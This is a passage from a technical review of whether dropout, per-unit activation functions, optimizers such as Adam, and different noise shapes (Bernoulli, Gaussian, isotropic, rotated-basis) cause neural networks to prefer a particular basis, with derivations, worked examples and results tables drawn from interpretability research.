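The rotation argument fails if the hidden units have their own activation function, because rotating the layer then changes the function the network computes. Such a network can still reduce the penalty by copying units. Suppose one unit with activation h and outgoing weights u is replaced by two identical units with outgoing weights u/2. The output stays the same, but each copy adds λ‖u/2‖²E[h²] to the penalty, a quarter of the original amount, so the total halves. With n copies it falls to 1/n of the original. This works with any activation function, but the network needs spare units.

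Copying a feature across units spreads it without mixing it with other features. When two features in a linear layer lie at 45 degrees to the unit axes, each unit responds to both. When two units are copies of each other, their shared feature also lies on the diagonal between their axes, but each unit responds only to that feature. An analyst who looks at units one at a time could find them easy to interpret and still miss that several units carry the same feature.

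Zhang and Xu illustrate the pressure to copy with two ReLU units whose outputs must add up to a positive target on each of two training examples. Many pairs of outputs have the right sum, but the sum of their squares is smallest when each unit supplies half. Both units must then have input weights (including the bias) that point in the same direction. Zhang and Xu call the clustering of input weights on a few shared directions condensation. They also prove a more general result for one-input ReLU networks that fit their training data exactly. If two units switch on in the same direction but at different points between the same two neighbouring training inputs, away from the ends of the data, a tiny change to the weights can lower the penalty and preserve the fit.

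They looked for condensation in networks with 1,000 tanh units per hidden layer, trained to fit a simple curve. They chose initial weights that normally change little during training, so any clustering would be easy to attribute to dropout. Without dropout, the input weights barely changed direction. When dropout removed 10% of units at each step, the input weights that stayed away from zero clustered around several directions. The same happened in ReLU networks.

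Two further experiments make it more likely that the penalty caused this. In the first, training without dropout on batches of two examples, which makes the gradients noisy, produced no significant condensation, so noise in general is not enough. In the second, Zhang and Xu trained a network without dropout until it fitted the data, then switched on either dropout or the explicit penalty. Either change moved the network to a condensed solution. All these runs used Adam, so the optimizer does not explain the differences between them, but another optimizer might allow a different amount of condensation.

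The pattern also appeared beyond one-dimensional curves, in a network with ten inputs and 100 hidden tanh units. The network was trained on 30 examples from a target that a single tanh unit could compute. With 50% dropout, the input weights of all the hidden units pointed in only two directions. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), units with opposite input weights can compute the same feature up to sign, so the two directions may represent a single feature.

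Zhang and Xu also trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, to classify small photographs. They looked for the smallest set of directions such that every unit's input weights had a similarity above 0.95 with at least one direction in the set. Relative to the number of units, this set tended to be smaller with 50% dropout than without it.

Condensation is good evidence that dropout encourages copies, but weaker evidence that the copies contribute equally to the output, because the experiments measured whether units share input weights and did not measure each copy's contribution. Zhang and Xu also note that a network trained with dropout on a single example does not condense, since many different units can then supply equal parts of the one required output.

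### Redundancy between hidden units

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, tested for shared information instead of shared weights. They trained networks with two hidden layers of ten units either to output the first of two input bits (COPY) or to report whether the bits differed (XOR). They used dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, with ten random starts for each setting.

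For each pair of hidden units, they estimated how much information each unit carried about the next layer and took the smaller amount as the pair's redundancy. They divided this by the information the pair carried together and averaged the result over pairs. Dropout significantly increased redundancy in the hidden layers on both tasks. It also reduced the information COPY networks retained about the second input bit, which the task didn't require. This resembles the linear result, in which the network drops weak directions and spreads the rest over its units.

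The measure compares the amounts of information that units carry and ignores the content, so it would still assign one bit of redundancy to two units that each carry one bit about entirely different things. A second measure gave consistent results, but it also compares amounts, separately for each state of the next layer.

In their other experiment, the researchers permanently switched off hidden units one by one after training. Networks trained with more dropout could lose more units before their performance fell, as one would expect if other units carried the same information. On COPY, these networks kept working until more than half their units were gone. XOR networks remained vulnerable to losing units that were informative only in combination with others, so dropout had not made every part of the computation redundant.

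Proca and colleagues cite supporting work by Lange, Rolnick and Kording, who found more clustering among similar units under dropout. They caution that their own networks have only tens of units and that larger ones may behave differently. Exact copies would produce redundancy, but so might units that mix several features in overlapping ways, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two.

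### Where the penalty stops being exact

The derivation requires a linear readout. If another nonlinear layer follows the noisy one, the average output under dropout generally differs from the output without noise, and the cross term no longer vanishes. The effect can then depend on the whole noise distribution, not just the mask covariance. Most hidden layers in a deep network are followed by another nonlinear layer, although the experiments on condensation suggest that the tendency to copy persists in at least some of them.

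Squared loss matters for a similar reason. Classifiers and language models usually train with cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. When the noise is weak, a similar penalty holds approximately, but it weights errors in each output direction by the loss's curvature in that direction. These weights vary between inputs and change during training. When the noise is strong, the approximation can fail.

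A linear network with r hidden units can transmit at most r independent directions, and the equalization theorems concern how to arrange those directions. For interpretability, their most important omission is superposition, where a network uses a nonlinear output to recover more features than it has units. Features arranged evenly, as in a pentagon, put equal loads on the units in every orientation. Equalization therefore explains neither the alignment seen in the ReLU output model under strong dropout nor the avoidance of the axes under weak dropout.

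## The view that the activation function and the optimizer set the basis

Dropout is rarely the only part of training that treats the axes differently from other directions. Most hidden layers apply an activation function to each coordinate separately, and most large networks train with an optimizer that scales each weight's update separately. On this view, these two choices decide which basis a network prefers, and dropout can only strengthen or weaken a preference that would exist without it.

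Researchers can test each cause separately in transformers, the networks behind most language models. Each MLP block has a hidden layer with an activation function. The residual stream has no activation function, so any preference for its axes must come from something else.

### Layers with an activation function

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* tests whether another basis would work as well as the one formed by the network's units. The researchers trained a convolutional network to 92% accuracy on small photographs, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights in proportion to the gradient. They then randomly rotated the first layer's values just before the activation function, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. They repeated this for each layer in turn.

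Retraining the later layers could not undo the rotations, as it could have in a linear network, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never learned anything. Adam cannot be the cause, because the network was trained with SGD. Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, prove that SGD has no preferred axes, because rotating the space of weights rotates SGD's path through it in the same way. The most likely cause is the activation function. However, the rotated layers were frozen and could not adapt, so a network trained in rotated coordinates from the start might do much better.

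In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer evidence from a much larger network, the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for small sets of components, called circuits, that let the model choose the right verb after a singular or plural subject, such as "the parents are". They tested each circuit by replacing every component outside it with its average value and checking whether the model still preferred the right verb.

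Circuits made of MLP hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP outputs, even though the outputs are a linear function of the hidden units. With a better method for scoring components, about 200 hidden units reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, making these circuits about as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. On most of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", changing a single unit's activation could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

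Arora and colleagues suggest that the coordinate-wise activation function explains the difference between hidden units and outputs. Their comparison does not isolate this cause, because the hidden layer also has more coordinates than the output. Searching for circuits in a randomly rotated copy of the hidden layer would be a cleaner test.

Llama 3.1 8B was probably trained without dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) say in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* that large language models do not use it, because they pass through their training data only once and overfit little. In their experiments, smaller models performed better without dropout. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) relies on that result and recommends randomly skipping whole layers instead of using dropout. This evidence concerns general practice, not Llama's own settings. If Llama was also trained without dropout,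 then computations can be sparse in single units without it.

### Outliers in the residual stream

Transformer blocks read from and write to the residual stream through linear maps, so in theory the stream has rotation symmetry. Elhage and colleagues, in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, therefore expected any large feature to spread over many coordinates. But in a transformer with 200 million parameters, they found that certain coordinates took extreme values. At a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had outliers, which they defined as values larger than 6 in magnitude.

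They also wanted a measure that did not depend on a threshold, and chose kurtosis. It treats the d coordinates of one activation vector as d samples with mean μ:

κ = [(1/d) Σᵢ (hᵢ − μ)⁴] / [(1/d) Σᵢ (hᵢ − μ)²]².

They averaged κ over many tokens, the words or word fragments that the model processes. Apart from its length, a random direction in a high-dimensional space looks like a list of independent normal samples. If every feature has a random direction, an activation vector is a weighted sum of such lists, so its entries should also look normally distributed, with a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far above 3 in the model's own coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

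A kurtosis above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not prove that there is none. Elhage and colleagues note that features could lie along the axes and still give a kurtosis of 3 if their own activations followed a normal distribution, though they think this unlikely for sparse features. In a layer of 1,000 units, a feature on a single unit gives a kurtosis of about 1,000, while the same feature spread evenly over all the units, with half its weights positive and half negative, gives 1. Both arrangements depend on the axes, but an analyst who looks only for values above 3 would miss the even spread that the linear theory of dropout predicts.

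Elhage and colleagues then tested two possible causes of the outliers. The first was layer normalization, which rescales the stream before each block. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale, and both steps depend on the basis. A version with no mean subtraction and a single scale for all coordinates left the tails at least as heavy. The second was the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which might favour keeping large and small values in separate coordinates. But rotating the whole trained model, which had the new normalization, barely changed its loss.

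They also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. In the "shared rotation" model, all the blocks used the same rotation, so they computed in one common basis that differed from the stream's. The stream's kurtosis fell to about 3, but the heavy tails reappeared in the blocks' common basis. In the "independent rotations" model, each read from or write to the stream had its own rotation, and only slight tails remained. Both models performed as well as the original, so the transformer could learn without the preference.

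The preferred basis followed the coordinates in which the blocks' weights are stored. Adam rescales updates in those same coordinates, and Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the preference to Adam because it was the strongest remaining basis-dependent operation.

They do not mention dropout, and whether their model used it is unknown. The model's shape matches the Anthropic models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), whose size formula gives 197 million parameters at a width of 1,280, but models with the same shape can have different dropout rates. Dropout on a block's output, before the rotation, would favour the same coordinates as Adam, so the rotation experiments could not have separated the two effects.

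### Replacing Adam

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It then changes the weight by −ηm/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. On the first step, every weight with a gradient well above ε moves by about η. If the gradient is (1, 0), Adam moves a distance of about η. If a gradient of the same length points along the diagonal, at (0.71, 0.71), Adam moves both weights by about η, a total distance of about 1.41η. SGD moves the same distance in both cases.

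Singh (2026) points out in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that a rotation still doesn't affect training with Adam if it only reorders the coordinates or flips their signs. Dropout has exactly the same symmetries, so the symmetry of a pattern in a trained network cannot show which of the two produced it. Singh also made copies of a transformer that computed the same function but differed by a rotation inside each attention head. Gradient descent kept the copies equivalent, apart from tiny numerical differences. With Adam, they stopped being equivalent at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%. This shows that Adam depends on the basis, but not that it aligns features with the axes.

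Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested how the optimizer affects outliers. They trained 130-million-parameter versions of the language model GPT-2. All the models in the table used a normalization with a single scale and a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
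|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

RMSProp also scales each weight's update separately. Kaul and colleagues introduced OrthoAdam, which applies a fixed random rotation to the gradient, computes Adam's step in the rotated basis and rotates the step back. The SGD models trained eight times longer than the others. With momentum, SGD reached a lower perplexity than Adam, so poor training does not explain SGD's low kurtosis.

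In an informal replication, two experimenters trained a transformer with 12 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of simple synthetic children's stories. Kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 3 with SGD with momentum, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. If the model used dropout, the dropout did not produce outliers under SGD.

The experimenters called this conclusive, but other results from Kaul and colleagues complicate the explanation. With OrthoAdam, kurtosis rose to 381 when the normalization had a separate scale for each coordinate, and to 323 with standard softmax. Separate scales break rotation symmetry, so they could create a basis preference themselves. The softmax result is harder to explain, because softmax acts on attention scores, not on the stream's coordinates. In a longer run with OrthoAdam and standard softmax, the high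 kurtosis was mostly at the first token, where it was 446, compared with 20 elsewhere.

The outliers appear in the same coordinates whatever the input, and Kaul and colleagues suspect that they are a by-product of the optimizer and don't represent anything in the text. Adam can therefore make some axes special without making the units more interpretable.

Adam seems to benefit from the usual coordinates of the weights. When Maes and colleagues ran Adam in a random rotation of the entire weight space, GPT-2 trained 16% more slowly and an image transformer 96% more slowly, while a convolutional network was barely affected. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah saw no such slowdown, but their rotations changed only the coordinates in which information passes between blocks. Rotating the entire weight space also mixes weights from different layers.

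### Dropout and the optimizer compared

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, varied both dropout and the optimizer in language models with 125 million parameters. Their kurtosis differs from the one above. They first compute sᵢ, the root mean square activation of each unit over many inputs, and then

K = [(1/d) Σᵢ sᵢ⁴] / [(1/d) Σᵢ sᵢ²]².

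K is 1 when all units are equally active on average, and it can be as high as d when one unit dominates. The same ratio appears in the linear theory of dropout. In the tied autoencoder with r hidden units, sᵢ² is the load on unit i, so dropout's penalty equals λT²K/r, where T is the total load. For a fixed T, the penalty is smallest when K is 1. If the linear theory applies to transformers, removing dropout should raise K.

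K rose in all three architectures that He and colleagues tested. Each column of the table includes the changes from the columns to its left. In the last column, they also replaced AdamW with SOAP, which applies AdamW in a rotated basis that it computes from the gradients.

| Architecture | AdamW with dropout | Dropout removed | Higher learning rate | SOAP instead of AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with layer normalization | 25.6 | 46.7 | 61.4 | 5.1 |
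| Gated attention | 4.5 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 16.7 |
| Without standard normalization | 3.6 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 1.2 |

In the standard architecture, changing the optimizer reduced K by a factor of 12, while removing dropout nearly doubled it. This fits the view that dropout is a minor cause. With gated attention, however, removing dropout increased K more than sixfold, and SOAP reduced it by less than half. Replacing the standard block with the one lacking normalization, with AdamW and dropout unchanged, also reduced K, from 25.6 to 3.6. He et al. attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between normalization and optimizers that scale each weight separately.

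Adam made a few units dominate in these models, and dropout appears to have counteracted this by evening out the units. The evidence is limited because the kurtosis values have no error bars. Removing dropout also improved perplexity, so the models differed in how much they had learned. The effect is still too large to dismiss easily.

### When dropout acts alone

The toy models are more direct evidence against the view that dropout hardly matters, because their features had no preferred orientation until dropout was added. Dropout can therefore set the orientation by itself when nothing else visibly breaks the symmetry. A ReLU layer, or a residual stream trained with Adam, already has a preferred basis, so dropout's effect there has to be measured relative to that preference.

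Anyone comparing noise schemes should therefore keep the activation function and the optimizer fixed. To isolate the effect of the noise, the hidden layer should be linear and the optimizer should behave the same way when the basis is rotated. The starting weights must also have no preferred axes, so they can be drawn independently from a normal distribution but not from a uniform one. SGD meets the requirement for the optimizer but can be slow. Singh describes a faster alternative, scalar-Adam, which replaces Adam's separate scale for each parameter with a single scale based on the mean squared gradient. Repeating the comparison with ordinary Adam would then show whether Adam strengthens, cancels or reverses the effect of the noise.

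Changing the optimizer and the noise together could also make it hard to tell a change in the number of features from a change in their orientation. Singh trained a product of two matrices to recover a hidden matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it. Gradient descent, scalar-Adam and two other rotation-equivariant optimizers each achieved a relative error below 0.3. Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 over a wide range of learning rates, and its solutions had higher rank. Dropout can also reduce the number of directions that a linear network transmits, so if an experiment switched from Adam to SGD and added dropout, either change could explain a low-rank solution.

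## Whether the shape of the noise matters: Bernoulli, Gaussian and isotropic

Noise schemes can differ in the distribution of their random numbers and in how they treat the axes. "Gaussian" describes only the distribution. Gaussian dropout and isotropic noise both use normally distributed numbers, but only Gaussian dropout singles out the axes, because it scales each unit separately.

### Bernoulli and Gaussian dropout

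For squared loss and a linear readout, the penalty from Pal and colleagues depends only on the mask covariance. Bernoulli and Gaussian multipliers with the same λ have the same covariance, so they add exactly the same penalty and favour the same basis and feature orientations, whether the noise is weak or strong. The results on equalized linear networks also apply to Gaussian dropout.

With a nonlinearity after the noise, the two schemes are only approximately equivalent. If the loss is a smooth function L of the noisy activations, weak independent multipliers raise its average by about

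(λ/2) Σᵢ hᵢ² ∂²L/∂hᵢ².

This expression also contains only λ. The shape of the distribution affects later terms, which involve its third and fourth moments and matter more as the noise increases.

Gaussian dropout can reverse the sign of a unit's activation, which Bernoulli dropout cannot do because its multiplier is never negative. At a dropout rate of 0.1, where λ = 1/9, a normal multiplier with the same variance as the Bernoulli one is negative only about once in 700 draws. At a rate of 0.9, where λ = 9, Bernoulli dropout sets a unit to zero nine times in ten and otherwise multiplies its activation by ten. The matching normal multiplier has a standard deviation of 3 and is negative 37% of the time.

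Bernoulli and Gaussian dropout seem to have differed little in accuracy in practice. In *Categorical Perception*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021) remark that other types of noise, such as multiplicative Gaussian noise, work "just as well" as Bernoulli noise, citing Srivastava and colleagues (2014), who discussed both. But this remark is about regularization, and two networks can be equally accurate even if their features have different orientations.

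Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal describe an experiment by Bouthillier and colleagues that suggests why accuracy might not depend much on the noise distribution. The experiment turned dropout noise into extra training inputs. For each noisy activation vector, the researchers looked for an input that would produce nearly the same activations without noise. Training a network on these inputs without dropout gave results similar to those of dropout. If dropout helps mainly by supplying varied examples, many kinds of noise should work about equally well, including kinds that favour no axes.

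### An isotropic control with the same power

To test whether dropout's axes matter, an experimenter needs noise of the same overall strength that has no axes. Dropout gives an activation vector h a total variance of Σᵢ λhᵢ² = λ‖h‖². Isotropic noise has the same total if each of the n units receives independent normal noise with variance λ‖h‖²/n:

N(h) = h + √(λ/n) ‖h‖ ε.

This noise respects rotation, because rotating h leaves its length unchanged and rotating ε leaves its distribution unchanged.

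The noise has to grow with ‖h‖ for the comparison to be fair. If its variance were fixed, the network could double its activations and halve the outgoing weights. The output without noise would stay the same, but the output variance caused by the noise would fall to a quarter. This rescaling doesn't reduce the effect of dropout or of the scaled control, because in both cases the noise doubles when the activations double.

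Dropout and the isotropic control can impose different penalties even when their total variance is equal. With a linear readout, the control adds (λ/n) Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖² E‖h‖² to the squared loss. Suppose a layer of 1,000 units with tied weights stores a single feature of unit length. When the feature has the value 1, dropout adds a penalty of λ if the feature is on one unit and λ/1,000 if it is spread evenly over all of them. The isotropic control adds λ/1,000 whatever the feature's orientation, which equals dropout's smallest penalty. If the features are orthonormal (mutually perpendicular and of unit length) and fill the layer, both schemes add λ‖h‖².

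A network trained with the control might therefore store more features simply because the noise does less harm, a reason unrelated to alignment. So experimenters should measure the features' orientation separately and compare networks that store similar numbers of features.

### When the output is clipped

The equivalence between Bernoulli and Gaussian dropout breaks down if a ReLU follows the readout, as in the ReLU output model. A small example shows by how much. Take two hidden units and two orthonormal features, with tied weights, no bias and λ = 1, which is a dropout rate of 0.5. The first feature has the value 1 and the second is absent, so the correct outputs are 1 and 0. If the first feature makes an angle φ with the first unit's axis, the noisy readings before any ReLU are

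r₁ = m₁cos²φ + m₂sin²φ and r₂ = (m₂ − m₁) sin φ cos φ.

With a linear readout, neither the shape of the noise nor the orientation affects the total expected squared error. Under Bernoulli and Gaussian dropout, the error is λ at every angle, as it is for any full set of perpendicular features, so it is 1.00 for both. Isotropic noise gives each reading a variance of 1/2, which also adds up to 1.00.

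With a ReLU on the outputs, both matter. Under Bernoulli dropout with the features on the axes, the first reading is 0 or 2 and the second is always 0, so the cost is still 1.00. At φ = 45 degrees, on the diagonal, the four equally likely masks give first readings of 0, 1, 1 and 2, with an average squared error of 1/2. The second reading is 1 for one mask, −1 for another and 0 for the other two. The ReLU sets the −1 to 0, so this reading's average squared error is 1/4 and the total cost is 0.75.

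The same calculation for any angle and any dropout rate gives a cost of

λ(1 − ¼ sin²2φ),

which is always lowest on the diagonal. Off the axes, some of the noise reaches the reading of the absent feature, where ReLU removes about half of the resulting squared error. On the axes, all the noise falls on the feature that is present, and because Bernoulli multipliers are never negative, ReLU has nothing to remove.

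Gaussian multipliers can be negative, so ReLU also reduces the error on the axes. There the first reading is normal with mean 1 and variance 1. It falls below zero 16% of the time, and ReLU limits the squared error in those cases to 1, which lowers the expected squared error from 1.00 to 0.758. On the diagonal, both readings have variance 1/2, and their expected squared errors after ReLU are 0.436 and 0.250, for a total of 0.686.

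Isotropic noise gives a loss of 0.686 at every angle. Gaussian dropout gives the same loss on the diagonal, because both units have the same activation there. Its independent normal multipliers then produce independent normal noise of equal variance, which is identical to the isotropic noise.

The preference for the diagonal depends on which features the model stores. Suppose it also stores the opposites of the two features, making two antipodal pairs, and only the first feature is active. A negative reading for an absent feature is now a positive reading for its opposite, so ReLU can no longer remove that error. The table gives the total loss over all outputs at λ = 1.

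| Noise | Two features, on the axes | Two features, on the diagonal | Two antipodal pairs, on the axes | Two antipodal pairs, on the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli dropout | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian dropout | 0.758 | 0.686 | 0.833 | 0.950 |
| Isotropic control | 0.686 | 0.686 | 0.950 | 0.950 |

With antipodal pairs, Bernoulli dropout has no preferred orientation, while Gaussian dropout favours the axes. Only sign reversals make a difference here. If the active feature's reading is −0.5, for example, a linear readout has a squared error of 2.25 on that feature, whereas ReLU reduces this to 1 and adds an error of 0.25 on the opposite feature. Under Gaussian dropout, reversals happen 16% of the time on the axes and 8% on the diagonal, so ReLU reduces the error more on the axes.

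The differences between Bernoulli and Gaussian dropout shrink when the noise is weaker. At λ = 0.25 (a dropout rate of 0.2), the two-feature model's loss is 0.250 on the axes and 0.188 on the diagonal under Bernoulli dropout, and 0.240 and 0.187 under Gaussian dropout. The loss is still about a quarter lower on the diagonal in both cases. In this example, clipping creates the preference for an orientation, and the shape of the noise changes that preference noticeably only when the noise is strong.

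The two-feature example agrees with the toy experiment at low dropout rates, where features avoided the axes. It does not explain why features aligned with the axes at rates above about 50%, because the diagonal has the lower cost in the example at every rate. Even if training can shrink the weights and make the output bias negative, the lowest possible Bernoulli cost at a rate of 0.5 is 0.43 on the diagonal and 0.50 on the axes.

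The calculation leaves out much of what the trained models had to handle, including features with values between 0 and 1 and inputs with several active features. Rerunning that experiment with Gaussian dropout would help test two possible explanations. If strong dropout aligns features because whole units disappear, Gaussian noise should align them less, since it almost never produces an exact zero. If sign reversals in antipodal pairs are important, Gaussian noise should align features more.

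### Dropout in a rotated basis

Comparing Bernoulli dropout with isotropic normal noise changes two things at once, the shape of the noise and its axes. A cleaner control keeps the Bernoulli multipliers but applies them to the components of h in a randomly rotated basis. For a fixed basis of perpendicular unit vectors g₁, …, gₙ, the noise has covariance

λ Σᵢ (gᵢ·h)² gᵢgᵢᵀ.

If the scheme draws a fresh, uniformly random basis at every step, each gᵢ is equally likely to point in any direction. The average of (g·h)²ggᵀ over all unit vectors g is (‖h‖²I + 2hhᵀ)/(n(n+2)), and adding the n terms gives a covariance of

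λ(‖h‖²I + 2hhᵀ)/(n+2).

Rotating h to Rh changes hhᵀ to RhhᵀRᵀ and leaves ‖h‖²I unchanged, so the covariance rotates with the vector, as the symmetry test requires. The whole distribution also rotates with the vector, because a uniformly random basis is still uniformly random after a rotation. The total variance is λ‖h‖², the same as for ordinary dropout.

This noise is not isotropic, because its variance along the activation vector h is three times its variance in any perpendicular direction. With two units, three quarters of the variance is along h, compared with all of it for ordinary dropout when h lies on an axis and half when h lies on the diagonal. But the extra variance follows h, so it favours no fixed direction. In the two-feature ReLU example, the loss under this scheme is 0.875 at every angle, which is the average of the ordinary Bernoulli loss over all angles.

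Rahmani and Atia, in *Data Dropout in Arbitrary Basis for Deep Network Regularization*, tested a version of this idea on networks that classified handwritten digits. Besides random bases, they tried a Hadamard basis, in which each of the N directions weights every unit by 1/√N or −1/√N. They trained each network for 50 epochs without dropout, then for another 200 with dropout in one of the three bases, at a rate of 0.2 on the inputs and 0.5 on later layers. The fully connected network trained on 20,000 images and the convolutional one on 15,000. In the convolutional layers, the rotation mixed channels but not positions.

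| Network | Hadamard basis | Random bases | Standard basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 2.38 | 2.14 | 2.03 |
| Convolutional | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

The numbers are the best performance gains from dropout, based on test error, but the paper doesn't give their unit. Both rotated versions did better than standard dropout in both networks, but the differences are small and the paper reports no repeated runs. The Hadamard basis did better than the random basis in only one of the two networks. The safest conclusion is that dropout can reduce overfitting without using the units' own axes.

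Rahmani and Atia did not examine what individual units represented, and their design would make such a comparison difficult. Each network had already trained for 50 epochs before dropout began, and its ReLUs singled out the units' axes throughout. Rahmani and Atia also changed the random basis only between epochs, so the noise had fixed axes within each epoch. A cleaner test would apply the noise to a linear layer from the start of training, with a new basis at every step.

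Dropout in a fixed Hadamard basis would be interesting to test in the same way, because the linear theory predicts, counterintuitively, that it could concentrate a feature on one unit, whereas ordinary dropout spreads it over units. The privileged basis is now the Hadamard basis, and the penalty favours spreading a feature evenly over its directions. A feature on a single unit is already spread this way, because every Hadamard direction gives that unit a weight of the same size. If the layer stores one feature of unit length, the penalty is λ/N when the feature is on a single unit and λ when it lies along a Hadamard direction.

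### Additive noise that favours the axes

Independent normal noise added to the activations also breaks rotation symmetry if its variance differs between units. With a linear readout and fixed variances σᵢ², it adds Σᵢ σᵢ²‖uᵢ‖² to the squared loss. Suppose a two-unit layer has variances of 0.5 and 1.5 and stores two orthogonal features with squared strengths 4 and 1. The added loss is 0.5·4 + 1.5·1 = 3.5 if the stronger feature is on the less noisy unit, 5 if the features are at 45 degrees to the axes, and 6.5 if the two features swap units. The noise therefore favours alignment with the axes, and it also distinguishes one axis from the other, which dropout at a uniform rate cannot do.

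The best-studied example of unequal additive noise is the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a few latent units, adds noise to them and reconstructs the input. For each latent unit j, the encoder chooses both a mean μⱼ and a noise variance σⱼ² that depend on the input. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus

½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1),

which discourages the network from making the noise very small.

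Variational autoencoders often learn latent units that each control one recognizable property of the data, such as the direction a face is turned. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) investigated why in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. They proved that rotating the latent units does not change the idealized training objective. But in practice, designers require a diagonal noise covariance, which makes the noise in each latent unit independent and breaks this rotational symmetry. Rolínek and colleagues assume that designers did this for computational convenience, hence the "accident" in the title.

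A linear decoder shows how the restriction favours alignment. If uⱼ holds the outgoing weights of latent unit j, the noise adds Σⱼ σⱼ²‖uⱼ‖² to the reconstruction error. When the variances are small, the rest of the objective depends on the noise almost entirely through Σⱼ log σⱼ². For a fixed value of that sum, the added error is smallest when σⱼ² is inversely proportional to ‖uⱼ‖², so that every latent unit contributes equally. The added error is then proportional to the geometric mean of the ‖uⱼ‖². Rotating the latent units changes this mean, which is smallest when the vectors uⱼ are orthogonal.

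For the earlier example of two features with squared strengths 4 and 1, the geometric mean is √(4·1) = 2 on the axes and 2.5 at 45 degrees, where both units have ‖uⱼ‖² = 2.5. The variational autoencoder therefore favours the axes, whereas dropout favours 45 degrees, where its penalty was 12.5 rather than 17. The encoder can assign less noise to the latent unit that carries the stronger feature, which works best when the two features are on separate units. Dropout fixes the noise in proportion to the activation, so the network can reduce the penalty only by spreading the features' strength more evenly across the units.

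For nonlinear decoders, Rolínek and colleagues show that the noise favours a similar arrangement locally, in which small changes to different latent units alter the output in orthogonal directions. They connect this to principal component analysis, which describes data along perpendicular directions in order of variance, and their experiments support the theory. Like the preference created by dropout's penalty, this one disappears when the features fill the layer and are equally strong, because every rotation then gives orthogonal vectors of the same length.

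Additive noise with equal variances can also break rotational symmetry if it isn't normally distributed, as in the earlier example of uniform noise. A random vector with independent coordinates keeps its distribution under every rotation only if the coordinates are normal with mean zero and equal variance, a result usually credited to Herschel and Maxwell. This asymmetry doesn't affect the penalty for a linear readout with squared loss, because that penalty depends only on the noise's covariance.

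With a ReLU readout, this noise can favor one orientation over another, but not always the same one. In the earlier two-feature model, adding +1 or −1 to each unit with equal probability gives a loss of 1.50 on the axes and 1.25 on the diagonal. If both outputs have a bias of −0.5, the losses become 0.75 and 0.79, so the axes are now slightly better. The better orientation depends on both the noise distribution and the output bias, so knowing that a noise scheme breaks rotation symmetry is not enough to predict alignment.

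In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues include neural noise among the causes of incidental polysemanticity, in which features share a unit even though the layer has enough units to separate them. With random starting weights, two unrelated features in a layer of n units have a 1/n chance of starting out strongest on the same unit, and training can then strengthen the overlap. With 256 features and 256 units, about 127 pairs start out this way on average.

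In a linear hidden layer with no other source of asymmetry, noise can have this effect only if its distribution favours the units' axes. Independent normal noise with equal variances could not favour a feature's leading unit over any other direction. Noise that does favour alignment might increase polysemanticity by drawing two features onto an axis they both started near. An experimenter who looked only for a drop in polysemantic units could therefore miss the alignment.

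If each hidden unit has its own activation function, even isotropic noise might change what single units represent. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* that training networks to handle random noise made neurons fire sparsely and specialize in high-variance features of the data. A ReLU could produce this effect even if the noise has no special axes. When a unit's input is far below zero, moderate noise leaves its output at zero, so the unit passes no noise on. Keeping most units silent most of the time would protect the next layer from noise.

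In such a network, a difference between training with dropout and training without noise could be a general effect of noise. The isotropic control helps to separate this from an effect of dropout's axes, if the experimenter applies both at the same point, before or after the ReLU. Isotropic noise added after the ReLU disturbs units that output zero as well as active ones, which removes the advantage of outputting zero, whereas dropout leaves those units at zero.

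## Whether masking weights instead of units changes the preferred basis

The schemes compared so far apply noise to activations. DropConnect applies it to the weights between two layers, so it could single out the axes of the earlier layer, the later layer, or both.

Let x_b be the value of input coordinate b, and let v_bi be the weight from that coordinate to unit i. With a separate multiplier m_bi on each weight, unit i receives

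zᵢ = Σ_b m_bi v_bi x_b.

This sum is the unit's pre-activation, its value before the activation function. In this notation, the noise variance given earlier is λ Σ_b v_bi² x_b². No two units share a multiplier, so for a given input the noise in different units is uncorrelated. The noise covariance is therefore always diagonal in the receiving units' coordinates, as it is for ordinary dropout, so DropConnect fails the test for rotation symmetry in the same way.

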